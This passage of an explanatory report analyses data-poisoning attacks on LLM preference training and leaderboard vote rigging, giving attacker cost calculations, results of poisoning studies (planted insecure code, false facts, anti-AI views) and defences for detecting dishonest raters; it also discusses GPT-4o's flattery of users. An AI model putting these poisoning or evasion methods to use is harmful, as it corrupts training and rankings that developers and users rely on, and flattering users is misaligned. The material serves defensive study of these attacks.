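The result is exact only for log-linear models, which weigh a fixed list of features and are much simpler than a chatbot. The tests were also small. In one, the method found all seven of the reversals it had to find among 50 comparisons, but the researchers had constructed the target so that those seven would reach it. A follow-up, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), uses the same property for defence. A developer can calculate which pairs would do the most damage if someone had reversed them, and drop those pairs or give them less weight. This limits the harm without anyone having to identify the false labels,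 but it also throws away honest judgments, often from the comparisons where the two responses differed most.

Poisoning was less effective in a more realistic test. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned datasets that also improve a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to adopt them. In one experiment, they poisoned 10% of the pairs in HH-RLHF so that the preferred response was negative about AI whenever the subject came up. After DPO training, Pythia-2.8B expressed this view unprompted in 30% of its answers to new questions about AI and Qwen2.5-7B in 7%, up from 1% for both. Helpfulness scores also rose, by 1 point for Pythia and 18 points for Qwen.

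After training, both models gave the negative response a higher probability than its rival on about 99% of the poisoned pairs. But a model can rank a response higher and still rarely write it, because both responses can remain unlikely compared with everything else the model might write. When the researchers instead poisoned fine-tuning examples, which a model learns to imitate directly, success rates ranged from 82 to 100%. They ran each configuration only once, so the exact figures may depend partly on chance.

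The effect of false labels also depends on the training method. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reversing 2% of the labels planted a hidden harmful behaviour under DPO, while reversing 5% had almost no effect when the labels were first used to train a separate reward model.

### An attack that uses only prompts and ratings

Ordinary users have none of these powers. They cannot write the response, and a model will rarely produce, unprompted, the particular falsehood they want to reward. Hillel and colleagues found a way to get the model to produce it. The user's prompt gives the model a true reply and a false one and tells it to pick one at random. The user then gives a thumbs-up if the false reply appears and a thumbs-down if the true one does.

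False ratings can change what the model tells other people only if the rated prompt resembles the questions they later ask. The model also has to give the false reply fairly often, since users can only approve replies they see, but not every time, since approval would then have little left to change. The ratings have the most effect when the model is equally likely to give either reply.

When the researchers tried such prompts, GPT-5 gave the false reply 43% of the time, and the two smaller models they planned to train gave it 47% and 68% of the time. They did not train GPT-5, so its result shows only that a strong model can be prompted to give the false reply, which is the starting point of the attack.

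In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, using KTO, the method that trains on single ratings. Most runs used 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker. The researchers tried to teach the model about an animal that doesn't exist, to teach it false financial news such as a sudden 9% fall in the stock market, and to make it write code that skips the check on whether a website is genuine. They then tested the trained model on plain questions without the random choice.

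| False content | Attacker's ratings | Ordinary ratings | Chosen in multiple-choice tests | Given in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | 51–65%, up from 5% | Original answers returned |
| False financial news | 200 | 1,800 | 81%, up from 34% | Original answers returned |
| False financial news | 100 | 10,000 | 73%, up from 34% | – |
| Insecure code | 200 | 1,800 | 53% | 60% |

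For the invented animal, the success rate was 51% with the basic prompt and 65% when the attacker also included the question that people would ask later. General ability hardly changed in any of these runs, so a developer who checked only the usual benchmarks would have missed the attack, as with the poisoned reward model in *Best-of-Venom*.

The multiple-choice tests of invented facts offered two answers, so a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. A rise from 5 to 51% therefore shows that the attack removed the model's preference for the right answer, but not that it created a preference for the false one. The 65% result is better evidence of such a preference. On the financial news questions, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time even before the attack, so its preference for the right answer was already weak.

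The open-ended results matter more, because people seldom give a chatbot two answers to choose from. With datasets of up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them from the attacker, the model still answered from its earlier training instead of repeating the invented facts or false news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave poisoned answers 16% of the time, but no single user could supply half of a large company's feedback.

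A likely reason is that the multiple-choice test resembles the attack. In both, the model only has to pick a false statement that is already in front of it. An open-ended question requires the model to produce the statement from memory, and choosing it repeatedly may not teach the model to do that. Hillel and colleagues also trained the model on plain questions paired directly with false answers they had written. With the same share of poisoned data, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. So preference training can change what a model treats as fact, but an attacker who has to work through the model's own choices loses most of that power.

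The insecure code is the exception, and the most worrying result. Before the attack, the model could already write code that skips the security check, since plenty of code on the internet does so. The ratings only had to make this more common. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model between things it has already learned than to override them with something new. Every chatbot can already flatter users, so the failure to teach open-ended facts about an imaginary animal should do little to reassure a developer worried about sycophancy.

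The training method made a large difference. When the researchers repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO, the poisoned answer appeared in 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open-ended answers. They describe these effects as comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51 to 65%. They conclude that the weakness is not specific to one method, which may be right, since the effect also appeared with DPO. The difference would still matter to a developer choosing between methods, especially as thumbs ratings suit KTO.

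### How far the experiment resembles a real product

In these experiments, a script assigned the attacker's ratings and the UltraFeedback dataset stood in for everyone else's, so no real users took part. This matters most for the finding that 100 false ratings still worked among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false ratings worked because they all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't cancel them. That is plausible for an animal nobody has heard of. But many real users ask about the stock market, and some would give a thumbs-down to a false report of a crash, which the experiment did not account for.

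The researchers also trained the model directly on all the ratings they had. A company may use only a sample of its feedback, filter it first, or combine it with other signals, as Meta did. Any of these could weaken the attack, but some could also strengthen it. When Meta over-sampled hearts, for instance, it would have multiplied any false hearts along with the genuine ones.

Researchers have not settled whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) supports the number. It reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour during the pretraining of models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. However, the attackers in that study wrote the poisoned text themselves, and little of the other training data counteracts a hidden behaviour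 tied to a rare cue.

Other work suggests that the effect depends on the share of data that is poisoned. Fu and colleagues found that the frequency of a planted name grew by a roughly constant factor with each further percentage point of poisoned data. Yang, Xu and Lai cite an earlier theoretical result that an attacker who adds pairs to a preference dataset must add a number proportional to its size. The two sets of findings may be compatible, because that theory concerns an attacker who wants to replace the model's whole behaviour, in which case every honest comparison can work against the attack. When an attacker wants to plant one odd fact or habit, only the few honest ratings that bear on it work against the attack.

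### The cost of a broad change

The same distinction makes it possible to estimate what an attack would cost. Suppose honest users have left N ratings on agreeable replies, and a share a of these are approvals. An attacker adds x false approvals. The new approval rate is

(aN + x) / (N + x)

Setting this equal to the attacker's target, b, and solving for x gives

x = N × (b − a) / (1 − b)

To raise approval from 50% to 60% in a dataset of one million ratings, an attacker would need to add 250,000 false approvals (1,000,000 × 0.1 / 0.4), making 750,000 approvals out of 1,250,000 ratings. The attacker needs more than 100,000 because each false approval also increases the total number of ratings. Someone who could edit the stored ratings would need to change only 100,000 disapprovals to approvals.

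An attacker who gave 250,000 approvals would supply one rating in five. One account rating 20 replies a day would take 34 years to give that many, but 400 fake accounts rating at the same pace would take about a month.

The calculation assumes that the developer uses every rating and weights them equally. If the developer trains on a random tenth of its feedback, the numbers of honest and false ratings fall by the same proportion, so the attacker still has to submit 250,000. If the developer counted only one rating per account each month, the attacker would need 250,000 accounts or much more time.

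It also assumes that every false approval goes to an agreeable reply. If the model agrees only 30% of the time, the attacker needs more than 800,000 exchanges to find enough replies to approve. Prompts that invite agreement would reduce that number, but the false ratings would then cluster on those prompts, and the model might learn to agree only in similar conversations. To make a model more agreeable everywhere, an attacker has to spread the ratings over the range of subjects people discuss.

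The last assumption, that the attacker must raise approval by ten percentage points, may overstate the number of false approvals needed. Suppose the reward model scores each kind of reply by the log-odds of approval, and honest users approve of agreeing and correcting replies equally often. Raising approval of agreeing replies to 51% takes only about 20,400 false approvals and creates a reward gap of 0.04. At the optimisation strength of s = 10 used earlier, that gap multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by about 1.5, compared with nearly 58 at 60% approval. A developer who optimises hard against user ratings therefore lets an attacker influence the model with fewer false approvals.

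### Why a narrow change can be cheap

In the formula, N counts only the honest ratings that bear on the behaviour the attacker wants to change. If users have left 1,000 honest ratings on favourable replies about a small company, and half are approvals, 250 false approvals raise the approval rate for those replies from 50% to 60%. The result is the same whether the developer holds one million other ratings or one hundred million.

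Attackers also benefit when users rarely give feedback. Meta's chatbot receives about one heart per 1,000 messages. At that rate, honest users would have to exchange about 200,000 messages on a subject to match 200 clicks from an attacker.

If nobody has rated replies on a subject, the attacker has no honest ratings to outweigh and needs only enough examples to move the model at all. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, 100 to 200 examples were enough to affect multiple-choice answers, and 200 were enough to get insecure code in open-ended ones. The estimate of hundreds of ratings for a narrow target comes from these results, and it is less secure than the arithmetic for the broad case. In a set of one million, 200 ratings are 0.02% of the data, about a fiftieth of the smallest share the researchers tested. The open-ended results for invented facts also suggest that some narrow targets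 would take far more ratings.

The simulated chatbot learned to mislead a small group of gullible users without any attacker, so a narrow fault is not by itself evidence of an attack. But a rational attacker would probably aim for a narrow fault, because causing one takes less effort than changing a chatbot's whole manner. For example, a company might want a coding assistant to recommend its product, or a criminal might want one insecure setting to become more common.

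### Adding to an existing tilt

An attacker needs fewer false ratings to cause a broad change if honest ratings have already produced most of the shift required. Suppose a model starts to flatter people noticeably once approval of agreeable replies reaches 60%, and honest ratings have brought it to 58%. By the same formula, the attacker needs 1,000,000 × 0.02 / 0.4, or 50,000 false approvals, a fifth of the number needed when starting from 50%.

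The tilt reduces the number of false ratings an attacker needs because approval starts closer to the target. It doesn't make each false rating more powerful. Moving approval from 50 to 52% would take only about 41,700 false approvals, because an evenly divided vote takes fewer approvals to shift than one already tilted toward approval.

In this example, honest users gave 580,000 of the 630,000 approvals, or 92%. The model would not have crossed the line without the attacker's 50,000 approvals, but if honest users had been evenly split, those approvals would have raised the approval rate only from 50% to about 52.4%. Bias and manipulation were therefore both needed to cause the flattery, and a developer who removed the false ratings would still have a model two points away from the same fault.

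OpenAI has not published how many thumbs ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, which was a broad change in the model's behavior. If there were millions, producing the whole shift with fake ratings would have taken hundreds of thousands of false approvals. If OpenAI used only 10,000 ratings of agreeable replies, adding 2,500 false approvals would have been enough to raise the approval rate for those replies from 50% to 60%.

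## Detecting accounts that vote dishonestly

Someone who submits hundreds of false ratings needs accounts, and a developer who keeps records of those accounts can look for any that rate in ways honest users seldom do. Researchers have tried this on Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot 3 and on the voting website Chatbot Arena, and their methods catch crude dishonesty fairly well. But all the methods compare an account's ratings with other people's, so the results depend on how those people rate.

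### Helpers and trolls

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States in August 2022. Visitors could give any reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for a thumbs-down from a menu. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe a plan to train later versions on this feedback, which they expected some visitors to abuse.

Paid workers who checked a sample of the ratings agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. The other 30% of likes weren't necessarily dishonest, because three workers judged each reply and it counted as disliked if any one of them disliked it. If each worker independently disliked 11% of the replies that users had liked, at least one of the three would dislike 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%, of them.

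In a companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) called people who give useful feedback "helpers" and people who give careless or malicious feedback "trolls". They built a benchmark, SafetyMix, in which simulated users each contribute about ten messages and label each one safe or unsafe. They started with correct labels and corrupted those assigned to trolls, who made up half of the users in each test. They then trained a small classifier on 200 of the labelled messages and measured its error rate on clean examples, where guessing would give 50%.

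They compared two main ways of finding bad labels. The first trains a model on most of the data, has it predict the labels in the rest, and discards the individual labels that disagree with its predictions. The second is the user-level filter described earlier, which discards everything from users who disagree with the predictions too often. A combined method removes the worst users entirely and then removes individual suspect ratings from everyone else. The table gives the classifier's error rate after each treatment, and its last column shows what a perfect filter would achieve.

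| Troll | Conduct | No filter | Single ratings | Combined | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reverses 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Does the same with messages that are hard to classify | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy | Labels mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Safe | Marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
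| Gaslight | Submits only hard, unsafe messages and marks them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

It helps to look at an account's whole record because many disagreements with the model are much stronger evidence of dishonesty than one. Suppose the model disagrees with an honest user 20% of the time and with a troll 70% of the time. On any single rating, the troll is only 3.5 times as likely as the honest user to disagree. Over ten ratings, the troll has a 65% chance of disagreeing at least seven times, while the honest user has a chance of less than 0.1%.

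Removing whole users without also checking single ratings worked less well than the combined method, leaving an error rate of 23% against standard trolls. It also discards correct labels, since even a troll who reverses 80% of labels gets the rest right. The combined method also made mistakes. Against standard trolls, only a little over half of the ratings it removed should have been removed, and when every user was a helper, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

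No method improved on doing nothing against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the hard, unsafe messages. The model that checks the labels learned about those messages only from the trolls, so its predictions tend to match theirs. A real attacker who targets a subject that honest users rarely rate, as in the narrow attacks described earlier, would have a similar advantage. The method that removes whole users caught 63% of the gaslight ratings without removing any honest ones, yet the classifier's error rate rose to 38%, which the researchers do not explain.

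The researchers then tested how well an existing safety classifier could find bad messages among 527 that people had typed to BlenderBot 3 in 81 conversations. Three paid workers judged whether each message was a good response. The classifier did better when its score for a message was combined with the average score of the sender's other messages. This supports the idea that people who misbehave tend to do so repeatedly. But the test didn't examine how people rated responses, so it is weak evidence about dishonest thumbs ratings.

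Later data suggest that rude users often rate sincerely. Xu and colleagues classed a BlenderBot 3 conversation as adversarial if a safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of conversations met this threshold. In these conversations, paid workers called 81% of the liked replies good, compared with 77% of replies with no feedback and 36% of those users had marked as off topic. A developer who ignored every user who insulted the chatbot would therefore lose a good deal of honest feedback.

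Xu and colleagues filtered real thumbs ratings by user, but this improved their reward model only slightly. A reward model trained only on paid workers' labels reached 88.8% accuracy, much better than one trained on the filtered ratings, and training on both barely improved on that. The comparison favours the paid workers' labels, though, because paid workers also labelled the test data.

### Votes that decide a public ranking

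Chatbot Arena, now known as LMArena, hides the models' names until a visitor has voted. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that this anonymity is weak because models can be recognised by their wording. They simulated attacks on an offline copy of the ranking, using 1,670,250 real votes from 477,322 users.

Among the top five models, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 false votes, and the other two took 1,236 and 3,125. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Near the bottom of the ranking, where models had received fewer honest votes, a one-place move took between 126 and 259.

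The attacker also has to wait for the right model to appear, because the site chooses the pairs. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took about 206,000 conversations, or 66 for every false vote. Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

(accounts needed × price of an account) + (actions × price of an action) + cost of learning to recognise the model

where the number of accounts depends on how many actions the site allows for each one. They put the last item at no more than $440. If the site allowed each account 100 votes, 32 accounts would be enough to raise the fifth-placed model to first. If it allowed each account 100 conversations instead, the attacker would need 2,060. Limiting conversations is therefore a much stronger defence than limiting votes, though it would also inconvenience honest people who use the site heavily.

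Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attack can require even fewer votes. Chatbot Arena fits the Bradley-Terry scores of all the models together, so a vote between two models slightly changes the scores of others. An attacker can therefore help a model even by voting in comparisons where it does not appear. In their simulations, hundreds of false votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

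When Huang and colleagues published their work in January 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no actual attempt to manipulate its ranking. The site already had bot protection and rate limits, and the operators were adding logins and more checks that voters were human. Someone has since claimed in an online forum to have rigged Chatbot Arena votes and made more than $10,000 on betting markets, but this is unconfirmed.

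The largest public dispute about LMArena has concerned AI companies, not fake accounts. 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* covered a paper by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, who argued that the ranking benefited a handful of large companies. One issue was testing before release, since a company that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best one can gain a higher score partly by luck, even if every vote is honest. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena replied that its rules for such testing dated from March 2024, and promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several versions.

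A change in the top-ranked model is weak evidence of an attack, because a few honest votes can also cause it. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, researchers at MIT and IBM found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. They advised ranking operators to screen votes for outliers.

### A test for unusual voting

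Huang and colleagues proposed a way to screen whole accounts. The site first uses past votes to calculate how likely an honest user would be to make each choice. It then multiplies the probabilities of all the choices an account made to get L, the likelihood of the record, and calculates

T = −2 ln L

Improbable choices make L small and T large. Finally, the site simulates many honest records of the same length as the account's. The p-value is the share of these records whose T is at least as large as the account's, and Huang and colleagues treat an account as suspicious if its p-value is below 0.01.

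Suppose an account votes in ten comparisons, and honest users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time in each. A typical honest record has seven votes for the stronger model and three for the weaker, which gives

T = −2 × (7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3) = 12.2

If the account votes for the weaker model nine times out of ten, T rises to 22.4. About 14 in every 100,000 simulated honest records would score at least this high, so the p-value is 0.00014 and the site would flag the account.

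The test can't detect accounts that vote for the stronger model too often, because T measures only how improbable the choices are. An account that votes for the stronger model all ten times has a T of 7.1, the lowest possible, and a p-value of 1, so the test can never flag it, even though honest users would produce such a record less than 3% of the time. To find someone promoting an already popular model, the site also has to check whether an account favours that model too consistently.

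Imitation weakens the test too. Huang and colleagues found that, in comparisons that didn't include the attackers' chosen model, the test could detect attackers who voted at random but not those who followed the public ranking. They suggested publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone copying it would make recognisable mistakes. If honest users prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, but the altered ranking implies 40%, an imitator is 1.5 times as likely as an honest user to vote for B and two-thirds as likely to vote for A. A voting record with ten more votes for B than for A would then be about 58 times as likely from an imitator as from an honest user. Larger alterations make imitators easier to detect but make the ranking less useful to everyone else.

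Min and colleagues tested three defences, and none fully stopped the attacks. Suspending accounts that repeated the same choice many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but attackers could avoid it by varying their votes. The likelihood test caught some of the more sophisticated attacks, but detection fell sharply when the attackers mixed in some ordinary votes, and they lost little of their gain by doing so.

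The third defence discarded any vote against a model that past results strongly favoured. At the strictest setting, the two most effective attacks still raised a model by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten at the loosest. This filter also distorts honest results. If honest users prefer A to B 75% of the time and the site discards every vote for an underdog with less than a 30% chance of winning, all the remaining votes are for A.

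### Honest records that look suspicious

Suppose honest users choose a certain model in 55% of its comparisons, and one account has chosen it 20 times out of 20. If the votes are independent, an honest user would do this with probability 0.55²⁰, or about 6 in a million. Among a million honest accounts with 20 such votes each, about six would therefore have this record, however damning it looks.

The probability that an account with a unanimous record is fake depends on how many fake accounts there are. About six honest accounts will vote 20 out of 20 by chance. If 100 fake accounts do the same, the site will find about 106 unanimous records, and 94% of them will be fake. If there are only three fake accounts, it will find about nine, and two thirds of them will belong to honest people. Each account has the same small p-value in both cases, so the p-value is not the probability that the account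 is honest.

The calculation also assumes that every honest user has the same 55% chance of choosing the model, but people's tastes differ. If one honest user in a thousand likes the model's style enough to choose it 90% of the time, each of those users has a 12% chance of a unanimous record. Among a million accounts, a thousand such users would produce about 122 unanimous records, 19 times as many as the simple calculation predicts for all the accounts combined. Removing these accounts would delete sincere preferences and unfairly lower the model's score.

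A looser threshold makes the problem much worse. At 0.01, the site could flag almost 4,800 honest accounts among the 477,322 in the Arena data. It could use the test to choose accounts for closer inspection, but it would need other evidence before discarding their votes.

Most accounts also vote too rarely for any test of this kind to work. Users in the Arena data cast an average of 3.5 votes each. An honest user who votes four times on the model in the example has a 9% chance of choosing it every time, so four unanimous votes are almost no evidence of dishonesty. An attacker with many accounts can cast this few votes from each one.

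### Estimating how reliable each rater is

When several people judge the same items, a developer can estimate how reliable each of them is without knowing the right answers. The standard method, which the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979, assumes that every item has a true answer and that, for each true answer, each rater has a fixed probability of giving each response. Ju and colleagues describe their trolls in the same way, with a small table of probabilities for each group. For example, a helper always reports the true label, and a safe troll always reports "safe".

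The calculation starts by treating the majority's answer to each item as provisionally true and measuring how often each rater gives it. It then estimates the answers again, giving more weight to the raters who matched those answers more often, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

For yes-or-no questions, if both answers are equally common and a rater is equally accurate on each, the rater's weight is ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is their accuracy. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.405. One 90% rater therefore outweighs five 60% raters who all vote the other way, since the five have a combined weight of 2.03. A rater who guesses has a weight of zero. A saboteur who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so the method counts their votes in reverse, which makes them as informative as the votes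 of an honest rater who is right 90% of the time.

This works well if raters make mistakes independently, but it can fail badly if most of them share a bias. Suppose ten people rate a set of flattering replies that contain bad advice. Seven approve because they enjoy the flattery, and three object to the advice. The first step treats the majority's approval as correct, so the seven seem perfectly reliable and the three seem always wrong. The next step gives the seven more weight and treats the three careful raters as saboteurs, counting their objections as further approval.

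More votes from the same people would not correct this. If one swaps "good" and "bad" for every reply and changes the raters' estimated accuracy to match, the method fits the votes exactly as well as before. Choosing between the two versions requires outside information, such as a set of replies that independent experts have graded, or the assumption that most raters are usually right. Flattery undermines that assumption, as do shared instructions and shortcuts that can lead paid raters to make the same errors.

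The method also needs several judgments of each item, which paid comparisons often have and thumbs ratings usually don't. The filters for BlenderBot 3 avoid this requirement by comparing each user with a model's prediction instead of with other raters. But the model learned from those users, so it will share any bias that most of them have.

A dishonest majority can mislead such methods just as a biased one can. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, studied a related problem in shared training, where hospitals jointly train a model without exchanging patients' records. Each participant sends in changes to the model computed from its own data, and a central system combines them. The researchers simulated ten honest hospitals training a model to predict deaths, and added fake participants trained on real records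 with the outcomes reversed. They scored the model on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

One defence took the median of the proposed changes so that a few extreme participants could not affect the result much. With five fake participants, the model scored 0.88, close to its normal level. When ten participants, half the total, were fake, it scored 0.19, which meant it usually ranked patients who survived as more likely to die than patients who died.

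### Accounts that act in step

Another approach is to look for accounts that behave too much alike, whether or not their ratings seem wrong. Tertulino and colleagues tested a defence that reduces the influence of participants whose contributions resemble one another. When the fake participants all sent the same random changes, the defence gave them no weight, and the model performed normally even when they made up 60% of all participants.

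The defence failed when the fake hospitals varied their contributions. The honest hospitals had learned from similar patients, so they resembled one another more than the fakes did. With five fakes and ten honest hospitals, the defence gradually shifted all the weight to the fakes, and the model's score fell to 0.46. Honest chatbot users could cause the same mistake. If thousands of people independently reward flattery, their ratings will look alike. A search based only on similarity may flag them and miss a smaller group of attackers who vary their ratings.

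Investigators therefore have a stronger case if they can link accounts through something other than their opinions. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* for ERC-8004, a public system in which anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet can rate AI agents that offer services. The system bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around the rule by funding a new wallet and rating from there. A rating typically costs between $0.003 and $0.055 in transaction fees, depending on the blockchain.

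The researchers traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, and grouped reviewers with the same funding source. This linked 73.5% of reviewers on the Ethereum blockchain, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Removing their ratings left 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of the rated agents, respectively, with no valid ratings.

Some of these groups' behavior is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator had funded 80 wallets, and each gave the top score of 100 to ten agents, for a total of 800 ratings. All but one of the wallets then made no further transactions. On Ethereum, nine linked reviewers submitted 90 ratings of three agents. If each reviewer had rated each agent once, there would have been 27 ratings, so at least 63 came from reviewers who had already rated the same agent. Xiong and colleagues use such counts to distinguish groups that repeatedly rate a few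 targets from groups that rate many targets once each.

Shared funding does not prove that one person controls the wallets. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay many customers' withdrawals from a single wallet, and an employer may fund its staff. Xiong and colleagues excluded automated contracts as funding sources when they grouped the reviewers, but the percentages still count linked reviewers, who are not proven to be fake. The evidence of common control is much stronger for the 80 wallets because their funding, timing, scores and later inactivity all support it.

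Links between accounts that don't depend on their votes, such as a shared payment card, also help detect attackers who cast only a few votes from each account. Suppose 50 accounts have each voted in four comparisons involving a model that honest users choose 55% of the time, and every vote is for that model. Each account's record is unremarkable, but the chance that 50 independent honest users would cast all 200 votes that way is 0.55²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁵². This calculation is valid only if the investigator grouped the accounts before looking at their votes. Among half a million honest accounts with four such votes each, about 46,000 would choose the model every time by chance, so an investigator who selected accounts by their votes could easily find 50 honest ones with the same pattern.

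Even if the 50 accounts really are linked, the link does not show why they voted as they did. They could be run by one attacker, employees of the company that made the model, fans who joined an open campaign, or a team using rented accounts.

Tertulino and colleagues tried to keep fake participants out altogether. In their system, a trusted authority checks each hospital and issues a digital credential, and the system rejects contributions from anyone without one. It rejected every fake, and the model performed normally even when fakes outnumbered honest hospitals by three to two. But the check did not stop hospitals with valid credentials from reversing their own data. When the two largest hospitals did this, the average score fell to 0.41. Combining the check with the median kept the score at 0.89, because the dishonest hospitals were then only two of the ten participants.

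A chatbot company could require a verified identity before it counts anyone's ratings. This would make it expensive to create thousands of fake accounts, but fewer honest users might bother to rate, and those who did might differ from those who didn't. It would not stop an attacker who rents verified accounts.

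## Which records would separate manipulation from ordinary bias

An identity check establishes who opened an account. To explain why a model changed, an investigator also needs to know what each rater saw, when and under what instructions they rated it, and what the developer did with the rating. The table shows what seven kinds of record would probably look like under each of the four explanations.

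| Record | Organic rater bias | Manipulated feedback | Cheating for pay | Open campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account age and links between accounts | Accounts of all ages with no unusual links | New, rented or long-idle accounts, often with a shared payment card, device or network | Worker accounts, some of them rented or run by one organiser | Mostly established accounts of real people, linked only by a forum or hashtag |
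| Rating times | Follow ordinary use of the product | Sudden bursts, or a steady pace for weeks | Faster than anyone could read the replies | A surge after an announcement or public appeal |
| Prompt text and who chose it | Users' own varied questions | Repeated or contrived prompts that draw out the target reply | The developer's prompts, sometimes with machine-written critiques | Ordinary questions, or wording copied from a public post |
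| Response and model version | Similar tilt for similar replies from any version | Approval depends on the target trait, even in poor replies | Approval depends on length, position or a chatbot's choice | Approval depends on the version, even when the replies are equally good |
| Task assignment and rater instructions | Tilt persists when the developer assigns replies at random, and may follow the wording of a guide | Tilt fades when attackers can't choose what they rate | Errors increase with short deadlines and unfamiliar subjects | Instructions are public and come from the campaigners |
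| Filtering decisions | Removing suspicious accounts changes little | Removing linked accounts removes much of the tilt | Removing rushed or inconsistent workers removes much of the tilt | Account checks change little, but leaving out the weeks of the campaign changes a lot |
| Data snapshot and reward weights for each training run | The habit weakens when the developer gives all ratings less weight | The habit weakens when the developer retrains without the linked accounts | The habit weakens when the developer retrains without the affected batches | The habit appears only in runs that used ratings from the campaign |

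Manipulation and ordinary bias tend to leave different records, but several causes can operate at once. Attackers can falsify some records by buying old accounts, spreading their ratings over the day and copying ordinary prompts. They can't alter the developer's own notes on what it filtered out and how it weighted the rest, so those notes deserve more trust if the developer made them at the time.

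Most of the records are weak evidence on their own. A burst of approvals could come from an attack, a campaign or a popular video about the chatbot. An attack becomes much more likely if the accounts share a payment card and rate nothing else. If the accounts are years old and someone posted an appeal on a forum the day before, a campaign becomes much more likely.

### Is the tilt widespread or concentrated?

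Suppose a developer holds 100,000 ratings of agreeable replies from 40,000 accounts, and 60% of the ratings are approvals. If people in general like agreement a little too much, approval will stay near 60% when the developer leaves out the 400 most active accounts. But if those 400 accounts gave 20,000 ratings, all approvals, and the remaining ratings are evenly split, approval will fall to 50%.

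The developer could instead give each account equal weight by averaging the accounts' approval rates. With 400 busy fake accounts, the average is 50.5%, close to the honest figure. But if the attacker spreads the same 20,000 approvals over 20,000 accounts, the average rises to 67%, which is further from the truth than the 60% found by simply counting ratings. A tilt that looks widespread is therefore good evidence of organic bias only if the developer has also looked for links between the accounts, using data other than their ratings, and found none.

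Feedback can also be concentrated in a few accounts without manipulation, because a few people usually do much of any voluntary activity online. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of #Keep4o, a campaign by ChatGPT users who wanted to keep GPT-4o. Of the 381 accounts that posted, the ten most active wrote 28.1% of the posts, one wrote 79, and more than half posted only once. These are posts rather than ratings, and some may be insincere because Lai did not exclude automated accounts. Still, an investigator should expect some concentration and compare it with a baseline, such as how unevenly ratings of replies about cooking or spreadsheets are spread across the same users.

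Heavy users may also have different tastes. People who use a chatbot every day for emotional support will probably give more ratings than average and may value agreement more. Removing them would reduce the tilt toward agreement even though nobody had cheated.

### Did the ratings change, or only their weight?

A model can become more sycophantic because people start to rate differently or because the developer gives their existing ratings more influence. Suppose the developer adds the user signal to its other rewards after multiplying it by a weight. If the user signal scores agreeing replies higher than correcting ones by some gap, it contributes the weight times the gap to the total. The change in this contribution between two training runs is

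(new weight − old weight) × old gap + new weight × (new gap − old gap)

The first term is the effect of changing the weight, and the second is the effect of the ratings themselves changing.

The contribution rises by 0.12 if the developer raises the weight from 0 to 0.3 while the gap stays at 0.405, or if the gap rises from 0 to 0.405 while the weight stays at 0.3. The first rise comes entirely from the weight and the second entirely from the ratings, but with everything else equal, the two models would come out the same. To tell which change happened, an investigator would need a copy of the ratings and a record of the weights from each run. With both, the developer could retrain the model on the old ratings with the new weights and see whether the habit appears.

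A change in the weight given to the ratings explains why the behaviour appeared when it did, but not why the ratings favoured agreement. False ratings could sit in a database for years and have no effect until the developer starts to use them.

Ratings can change without an attack, for example because a new group of users has arrived, the developer has moved the thumbs buttons, or a new model writes different replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who propose an audit for paid raters, suggest looking for sudden shifts in the ratings and checking whether they coincide with revised instructions, a new model version or a new vendor policy. Where records identify the raters, the audit would also check whether judgments drift during a working session and whether many raters shift at the same time. A sudden shift that matches no known event would justify a closer look at the accounts, though the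 developer may have forgotten to log the event.

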